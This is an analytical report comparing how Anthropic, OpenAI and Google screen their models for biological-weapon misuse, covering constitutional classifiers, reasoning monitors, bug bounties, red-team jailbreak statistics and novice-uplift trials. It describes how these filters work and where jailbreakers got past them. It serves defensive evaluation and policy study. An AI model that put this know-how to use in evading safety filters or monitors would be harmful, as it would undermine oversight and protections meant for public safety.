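Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyzes the request and the surrounding conversation, the second looks for dangerous inputs that appear harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation. This is a much clearer account of live screening than Google gave for Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. Punto Informatico also reports that Google now blocks more CBRN prompts than it did with earlier models. That is an improvement only if the model still answers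 ordinary biology questions.

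## Claude Opus 4: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, but released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic made part of this decision before the tests. After releasing the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before any model required them, and it expected to need time to find and fix their faults. The tests still led Anthropic to treat its two new models differently.

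### What Anthropic could not rule out

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous capability from tests that can confirm it. A model that does badly on a fairly easy test is probably below the threshold, but showing that a model is above it takes stronger evidence, usually from a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were of the first kind, and Claude Opus 4 did too well on some of them for Anthropic to rule the capability out.

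The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent (± 13), the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 percent (± 11) and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 percent (± 13). Anthropic reported that the Claude Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

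Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was on the acceptable side, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the published margins are 95 percent intervals, which Anthropic doesn't specify, the range for the true ratio is roughly:

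2.53 × e^(±√((13/25)² + (13/63)²)) = 1.4 to 4.4

The trial could raise concern about a model, but it couldn't have shown that one had passed the upper threshold of fivefold uplift. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that five times the control group's 25 percent is 125 percent, an impossible score. Even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. The post includes a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, acknowledging that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adding that the company measures uplift in several ways. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would also be impossible to meet if it means the difference between the two scores, because 25 percent plus 80 points is 105 percent.

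The other results were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| SecureBio's virology test | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
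| LAB-Bench, four tasks | human level on all four | three of four | approaching it on some |

Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on the first virology task, the strongest result against it. But the scores on both tasks give the model credit for the best of five attempts. On the second task, a model that succeeded only one time in five would still score well:

P(at least one success in 5) = 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

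A novice would have to know which of the five attempts was right. Anthropic makes this point about a different biology test, for which it prefers the average score.

Specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors too.

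Anthropic was also unsure how to translate such results into real-world risk. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, and its estimates depend on a probabilistic model that it did not publish. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, started from the ASL-3 decision and asked whether such tests measure amateurs' ability to develop biological weapons at all. Still, Anthropic had tested people as well as models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, lists Anthropic's trial and none from the other six. OpenAI published its study of novices with ChatGPT Agent the same month.

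### How a constitutional classifier works

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a pair of filters that screen messages and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had described the method in January. Developers build the filters in several steps:

1. They write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, one forbidden category is acquiring restricted chemicals, and one allowed category is explaining high-school chemistry.
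2. A helpful-only model writes questions covering all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Developers add ordinary harmless questions and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors instead of its users.
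5. They fine-tune one language model to judge users' messages and another to judge the answers.

The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry would tend to classify all chemistry as dangerous. If a new threat appears, developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples, but they then have to retrain the classifiers.

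The output classifier works while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the classifier gives a new score after each one. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the classifier has to learn to recognize a dangerous answer from its opening. Its training minimizes:

Loss = λ × L + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every position t in the answer

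Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, as language models normally do, and λ sets how much L counts.

The classifier can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so one false alarm is enough to ruin a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually change what p_t means during training:

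p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × (highest score so far)

In this formula, s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, a single high score counts against the rest of the answer, as it would in deployment.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. An explanation of how vaccines work might score around 0.05 throughout and reach the user in full. An answer that begins with general microbiology and turns into weapons instructions might score 0.1, then 0.4, then 0.85. The system stops it at that point, when the user has seen only the general part.

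### From a prototype to a product

Anthropic published results for several versions of these classifiers, which differed in what they blocked and how often.

| Version | Subject | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | CBRN | about 44% of all traffic | 183 active red teamers |
| Improved CBRN version | CBRN | about 1.74% | attacks collected against the prototype |
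| Improved chemical version | chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without it | automated jailbreaks |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | chemical weapons | none given | open to the public |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | biological weapons | none given | automated tests, bug bounty |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions for up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the effort took 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they usually cite "over 3,000".

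None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model. Nine answered more than six at that level. When the researchers required detail similar to the helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five. One report at first appeared to succeed completely, but the researchers traced this to a fault in the deployment software rather than the classifiers. They also concluded that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

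These are strong results, but nobody could have sold a system that refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of a sample of the red teamers' prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced that only to about 14 percent. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

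The researchers then built a version that used less compute to block chemical-weapons content, with a smaller model and more categories of harmless content. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone and less than 5 percent of the time with the classifiers. The test included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

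The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the inconvenience to chemists. The classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

### Four people get through

The automated test didn't measure how well this kind of system resists people trying to bypass it, so Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33.

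That defeated the system, though it took a great deal of time and skill. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports one universal jailbreak from the bug bounty, so some of the four presumably combined several techniques.

A grader also told participants how well they were doing, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice attacker would have no one to confirm that an answer was correct.

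Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks also made the answers worse, but its comparison is weak evidence that jailbreaking itself damages answers. On its grading scale, the successful answers averaged 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for a helpful-only model, or about 69 percent of the detail. However, participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so they had no reason to seek more detail. On the second question, the jailbroken answers outscored the helpful-only ones, 4.8 to 4.4.

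In a separate, more direct test, Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group used the internet, one also had a helpful-only model, and one had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.

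This design includes the helpful-only group that OpenAI's study of novices lacked. The result shows that this jailbreak removed much of the model's value to novices, but eight people per group are too few to show that it removed all of that value. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks have the same effect.

### What protected Claude Opus 4

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May were smaller than those in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that this might make them less robust. At launch they covered only biological weapons, which the company thought accounted for most of the risk. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* notes that early jailbreaks by outsiders, including FAR.AI, concerned chemistry and so fell outside the strongest protections.

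Before launch, Anthropic ran the release candidate through automated tests:

| Material | Share blocked |
| --- | --- |
| 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks applied, 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| successful attacks from the earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (the earlier system scored 93.1%) |
| questions from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| SecureBio's virology test | 72.3% |
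| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 64.6% |

A higher score is better in the first three rows. The last two are harder to interpret because both tests leave out the most hazardous questions. Anthropic presents the results as evidence of broad coverage and doesn't expect to block everything in these two tests. But the virology questions resemble the troubleshooting that virologists do, so blocking 72.3 percent of them suggests many scientists would also have trouble getting help. Anthropic promised few false alarms in production but published no rate for the deployed system at launch.

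Without the classifiers, Claude Opus 4 gave slightly more harmful answers than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to simple prompts that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with ASL-3 safeguards, the classifiers blocked all the harmful answers.

### Finding jailbreaks and repairing the filters

Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to stop every attacker. Its case for ASL-3 depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find and on the company learning of them quickly enough that attackers can't keep using one for weeks.

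Anthropic pays people to report jailbreaks because they may otherwise have a reason to keep quiet. HackerOne ran a bug bounty on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the new classifiers before launch, and Anthropic then continued the programme on Claude Opus 4. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and preserved more detail in the answers. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak, the top reward works out at $520 an hour. Anthropic recognizes that the bounty works only if criminals don't pay more, and it planned to compare its rewards with black-market prices.

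Anthropic also hires threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to the model. Like OpenAI's repair team, these firms would probably miss a jailbreak that an attacker kept private.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and engineers retrain the classifier on them. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days. Fixing a more basic weakness could take weeks or months.

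The later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme, so they probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new technique would. The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce these errors.

With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because it assumed an attacker would need help for weeks or months, and because most jailbreaks would weaken the model's answers.

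### Exemptions and stolen weights

Anthropic still monitors the vetted organizations it exempts from some classifier actions, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. Monitoring matters because someone who stole an exempt customer's API key would not need a jailbreak.

Anthropic added more than 100 security measures under the ASL-3 Security Standard to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The standard doesn't cover attacks by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights, or by states that specifically target the company.

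One measure takes advantage of the weights' size by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them. As an invented example, a file of one terabyte would take more than nine days to copy at 10 megabits per second:

Time = (8 × 10¹² bits) / (10⁷ bits per second) = 800,000 seconds

That would give security staff time to notice, even if the thief had already broken into the system. Anthropic called its version preliminary and did not yet claim its limits were low enough to achieve this.

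Anyone who wants access to the weights also has to use a physical security key, explain why they need access and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. Other controls block unapproved software on employees' devices and require additional reviews of sensitive code. About 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of Anthropic's target range of 5 to 10 percent. The protections were incomplete when Claude Opus 4 launched because Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

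### Cheaper screening in 2026

Anthropic replaced the basic design within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red teaming had exposed weaknesses in classifiers that judged messages and answers separately. Anthropic developed an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. This was more robust but used about 50 percent more compute than the previous generation, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage.

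The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it writes. Since the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. Its score at each token is a weighted sum:

z_probe = W · a + b

Here a is the list of internal numbers, and W and b are values learned in training. If the score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

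z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If a microbiology student's question scores 2.0 on the probe and −3.0 on the classifier, the combined score is −0.25, so a system that blocks anything above 0 lets the answer through. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI's two-stage monitor also saves money by using a cheaper check for most traffic, but its first stage detects biology, while Anthropic's detects signs of misuse. Anthropic's probe can therefore let ordinary biology through without a second check, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

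Anthropic tested the complete system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The system recorded its decisions without applying them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

| System | Cost compared with the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
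| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers advertise a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the compute-intensive exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. If that generation added roughly 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run a model, as the chemical version from January 2025 did, the new system would add less than 1 percent.

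Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the earlier 0.38 percent. Their own version of the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before the new design. Both intermediate systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is less certain. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that answers more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one, with no universal jailbreak that answered all eight. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would still have been:

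P = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) = 0.12

The new system may well be harder to break, but the difference could also be due to luck or to changes in the bounty's rules and questions since the earlier rounds. A bounty can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. No participant found one for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

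### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The CB-1 tests include the long-form virology tasks and SecureBio's virology test that Anthropic used for ASL-3 in 2025, so CB-1 appears to cover the same concern as the old CBRN-3 threshold, which was help for people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

*Section 2*, a set of online notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports newer results from a virology trial. People averaged 27 percent without the model and up to 68 percent with it, a ratio of about 2.5. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same ratio in the 2025 planning trial, although the two trials may be too different to compare directly. The newer models differed more clearly in the number of critical failures, which averaged 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using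 Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model could help a capable group considerably with known weapons without enabling it to create new ones.

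## How the three companies' safeguards and tests compare

The table lists the seven releases in order. "Not disclosed" means the company published nothing on that point for biology, though it may still have had a filter or run a test.

| Release | Capability finding | What the filter checks, and when | Type of filter | Published test figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (findings in June) | "incremental uplift" over web searches; CCL not reached | not disclosed | general safety filters, name only | not disclosed |
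| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices; below High | the model's answers; other checks not disclosed | reasoning monitor | caught 305 of 309 unsafe conversations in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, a higher standard "than we are sure is needed" | users' messages, and answers token by token as the model writes | two trained classifiers | blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples with known jailbreaks and 98.3% of earlier successful attacks |
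| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices; High as a precaution | messages, tool calls and final answers, in every turn | topical classifier, then reasoning monitor | recall of 96.0% for the classifier and 83.8% for the monitor |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | "cannot rule out" the CCL; alert threshold reached | some checks in real time, others after the answer; details not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
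| GPT-5, August 2025 | still "on the cusp"; High as a precaution | as for Agent; in the API, sometimes while the model writes | the same two models as Agent | 277 successes in 28,367 attempts on the model; 3 useful jailbreaks in about 380 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | "accurate and occasionally actionable information"; CCL not reached | guardrails "may include" query filters; timing not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

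### Filtering by topic or by forbidden content

OpenAI and Anthropic described their filters in enough detail to compare the designs. OpenAI sorts conversations by topic, then uses a reasoning model to check the biological ones against a written policy. Anthropic trained classifiers to recognize a narrower set of forbidden content and ran them on conversations about any subject.

OpenAI's approach can cause longer delays, because a reasoning model takes time to check an answer. For example, if an answer takes 20 seconds to write and another 5 to check, and the system holds it back until the check ends, the user waits 25 seconds for the first word. Anthropic's output classifier scores each token as it appears, so the user can start reading almost at once. A few seconds matter less for an agent that works on a task for several minutes than for a chat model. For GPT-5 in the API, OpenAI planned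 to hold back whole answers mainly for users it had already flagged.

The cost of OpenAI's design depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology:

Added cost = c₁ + q × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the topical classifier, c₂ is the cost of the reasoning monitor, and q is the share of traffic that the classifier passes on. As an invented example, let c₁ be 0.5 percent of the cost of running the main model and c₂ be 40 percent. If the classifier passes on 4.5 percent of traffic, the safeguards add 2.3 percent. If 80 percent of a biotechnology company's traffic is biology, they add 32.5 percent. A trained classifier that reads everything might instead add a flat 24 percent, which is roughly what Anthropic measured for its chemical version in January 2025. That classifier would be cheaper once biology made up more than about 59 percent of traffic.

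The companies' figures for computing used for safeguards are hard to compare, because OpenAI's is a maximum and isn't specific to biology. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16 percent of all computing to safety reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards add 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, which makes them 19 percent of the total.

OpenAI's policy forbids detailed help with high-risk dual-use biology even when the purpose is a vaccine. If the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's request, OpenAI counts that as a correct decision, so even 100 percent precision would leave some legitimate researchers without answers. Anthropic meant to forbid a narrower set of requests, but its classifiers still blocked 72.3 percent of SecureBio's virology questions, so the effect on a working virologist may have been much the same.

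OpenAI's monitor also depends on the topical classifier to first recognize dangerous biology content as biology-related, a step that could fail and that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did not have.

OpenAI can change its policy more easily because it doesn't have to retrain a classifier. The time saved may be small, since Anthropic could retrain within hours and both companies would have to test a change before relying on it. The kind of repair needed probably matters more than the time saved. A written policy is convenient when a company decides to forbid something it used to allow, but rewriting it may not help when attackers find a new way to disguise something already forbidden. Anthropic's method of training on many variations of the attack is the more natural remedy for new disguises. OpenAI also trained its classifiers further after the UK AI Security Institute reported weaknesses.

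Both designs can expose part of a forbidden answer. Anthropic's classifiers may stop an answer only after its beginning has appeared, and ChatGPT Agent, which describes its work as it goes, may briefly show material that the system later blocks. The beginning of an answer is likely to be general, but the agent's descriptions could include material from any stage of the task.

The designs later converged. In its 2026 system, Anthropic put a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, as OpenAI had done, and began judging each answer together with the message that prompted it. OpenAI already had the option of interrupting GPT-5 mid-answer, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon also combine several kinds of check. But the compute OpenAI's checks need still rises with the amount of biology in the traffic, while Anthropic's rises with the amount of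 traffic that looks suspicious.

### Different reasons for the same precaution

None of the companies claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They added safeguards anyway, but for different reasons and with different obligations:

- OpenAI gave o3 a monitor before the model reached the High threshold, so it owed no Safeguards Report.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High, which made a Safeguards Report compulsory.
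- Google responded to Deep Think's alert with a safety case that its framework did not clearly require.
- Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its policy then required it to act as though the model did.
- Google kept some safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro although the model had set off no biological alert.

Another company's rule would sometimes have led to a different outcome. OpenAI placed o3 "on the cusp" of the threshold in April, so o3 would have failed Anthropic's test of being sufficiently far below it. OpenAI would have needed the full set of protections three months before ChatGPT Agent. Deep Think would also have failed, since Google said it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro would have passed if one accepts Google's evidence.

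Anthropic's rule is the most demanding of these because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Outsiders can also check whether a company follows it, since a company that admits it is unsure has to act. OpenAI and Google reached similar decisions largely at their own discretion, which they could also use to relax their safeguards.

Acting without proof can still be reasonable. Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, r the share of the resulting harm that safeguards would prevent, H the size of that harm and C the cost of the safeguards, including lost help for honest users. The safeguards are worth having if:

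p × r × H > C

With invented values of p = 0.05, r = 0.5, H = 1,000 and C = 10, the left side is 25, which exceeds C, so the safeguards are worthwhile even though the model is 95 percent likely to be harmless. At p = 0.01 the left side falls to 5, and they are not. The case for the companies' precautions therefore depended on p not being too small, and in mid-2025 the companies had little direct evidence about p. Most of their tests measured knowledge or planning, not what novices could do in a laboratory.

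### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later provided the best evidence on that question. It reports a randomized trial of 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they fit OpenAI's description of a novice fairly well. This appears to be the trial whose preliminary results Google DeepMind cited when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

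From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used non-pathogenic stand-ins, and participants did not join the steps together. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory of materials but no protocols. They randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

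The group with AI could choose among models from all three companies:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series
- Google's Gemini 2.5 series
- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series, with GPT-5 from 7 August

Claude Opus 4.1 joined the list on 18 August, in the last week. The models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues don't describe them as helpful-only, so the models presumably kept their refusal training, though that training may rarely have affected such harmless tasks.

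The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759), and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

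Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. The researchers planned this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses more of the participants' results.

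The trial is evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, at least for hands-on work by people like these. It does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had surveyed experts and practised forecasters, who expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish the core tasks:

Expected ratio = 27.0 / 12.0 = 2.25

That is well above the estimate of 1.4 but still inside the interval. The trial was also less sensitive than planned, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks.

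Several results suggest why AI helped so little. Participants could get step-by-step instructions, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing sequences and choosing materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices often can't spot errors that an expert might have noticed, which fits what Anthropic's and Google's testers had said about errors in their models' plans.

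The result lowers the estimate of p, but not to zero. It supports OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence. It doesn't show that the 2025 precautions were a mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide before the trial ended, and waiting for the result would have meant releasing the models without the safeguards. The interval runs from slight harm to more than a doubling, so reasonable people can still disagree about how much protection to require.

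The trial did not test whether participants could acquire restricted materials, set up a laboratory or plan an attack. None of the participants were experts, whom OpenAI's threat model also covers. The result is an average, so it is weak evidence about the few people who might benefit most. The researchers warn against reading it as a worst case, since newer models and better tools could help more. Because the classifiers were off, the trial could not show whether the safeguards would have made any difference.

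The UK AI Security Institute got a more worrying result on a different task. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. Claude Opus 4 also helped people plan in Anthropic's trial, multiplying their scores by about 2.5. AI seems to have helped novices more with writing plans than with laboratory work, so a company that tests only written plans may overestimate its model's practical effect.

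### Why the test figures don't form a ranking

The figures in the last column of the opening table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Recall depends on which harmful examples a company chose to test. A success rate per attempt depends on who makes the attempts and how many of those attempts are any good. Hours to a jailbreak depend on the attacker's skill and how harmful an answer has to be to count. A refusal rate describes the model without its filters, and only for the prompts in the test.

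In a hypothetical example, filter A blocks 99.9 percent of crude attacks and 60 percent of skilled ones, while filter B blocks 95 percent of crude attacks and 90 percent of skilled ones. A skilled attacker needs five hours to prepare each attempt.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on a set with 10% skilled attacks | 95.9% | 94.5% | A |
| Recall on a set with 50% skilled attacks | 80.0% | 92.5% | B |
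| Success per attempt in a crowd where 10% of attempts are skilled | 4.1% | 5.5% | A |
| Average time for a skilled attacker to succeed | 12.5 hours | 50 hours | B |

Which of the two filters looks better depends on the measure used in each row. If Filter A's developer published the first figure and Filter B's published the second, A would appear to be ahead by more than three points, even though a skilled attacker would get past it four times as fast. None of the four measures shows how often either filter blocks honest biologists.

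The same thing happens with real figures. Gray Swan's participants had 277 successes in 28,367 attempts on GPT-5, and Anthropic's red teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its 2026 system. Taken at face value, GPT-5 was about 1,900 times as vulnerable:

(277 / 28,367) / (1 / 198,000) ≈ 1,900

But the Gray Swan figure counts individual answers, while Anthropic's counts techniques that work on most of a list of questions. OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six kinds of jailbreak. Counting those instead reduces the ratio to about 42:

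(6 / 28,367) / (1 / 198,000) ≈ 42

Even this comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because the 277 successes were against the model alone, and OpenAI's monitor would have blocked every real jailbreak in the sample the company reviewed. GPT-5 might do better if the monitor were counted. But the results don't show which company's system was safer, because the participants, questions and standards of success all differed.

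The times needed to find jailbreaks are also hard to compare. OpenAI calculated that each jailbreak reported in its API campaign took about 8.2 hours of work, but the figure is 127 hours if only the practically useful reports are counted. The average of about 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge excludes everyone who failed.

Refusal rates are useful for comparing one company's models on the same set of prompts, as with o3 and GPT-5. But a company that relies heavily on its filter might accept a lower refusal rate than a company with a weak filter, and its product could still be safer overall.

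### The same attackers against several companies

A fair comparison needs similarly skilled attackers to target each system with the same goal and standard of success. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models since November 2023, has come closest to this. *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (UK government, 18 December 2025) describes the Institute's first public overview as the product of two years of testing.

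The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time experts needed to find them was rising for certain models and categories of harm. For biological misuse, it increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

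That is a large improvement from a low starting point. If the earlier model had taken an expert ten minutes to jailbreak, the later one would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is less than a working day. A less skilled attacker would probably need longer, and would then have to keep using the jailbreak without the company noticing.

The institute's hours also don't directly test the companies' figures. An expert with the privileged access that OpenAI gave the institute might need only hours for something that would take an outsider weeks. The result is more useful for comparing systems that the same team attacked than for estimating how long a criminal would take.

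A comparison of two models also doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry. techUK, a British technology trade association, emphasizes in its summary *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. One developer's progress is therefore not evidence that another's product is well protected. A company that does well on biology may also have spent little effort elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it limited its first ASL-3 classifiers to biological weapons. The institute would have to publish its results by name to rank OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

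Later red teaming also found ways past filters that companies had already deployed.

### What the companies keep back

The companies have a good reason to withhold some of their evidence, such as OpenAI's full Safeguards Report and Google's threat models. If these were published, an attacker could try the jailbreaks that an early version of OpenAI's monitor missed, or learn from a threat model where help would be most valuable.

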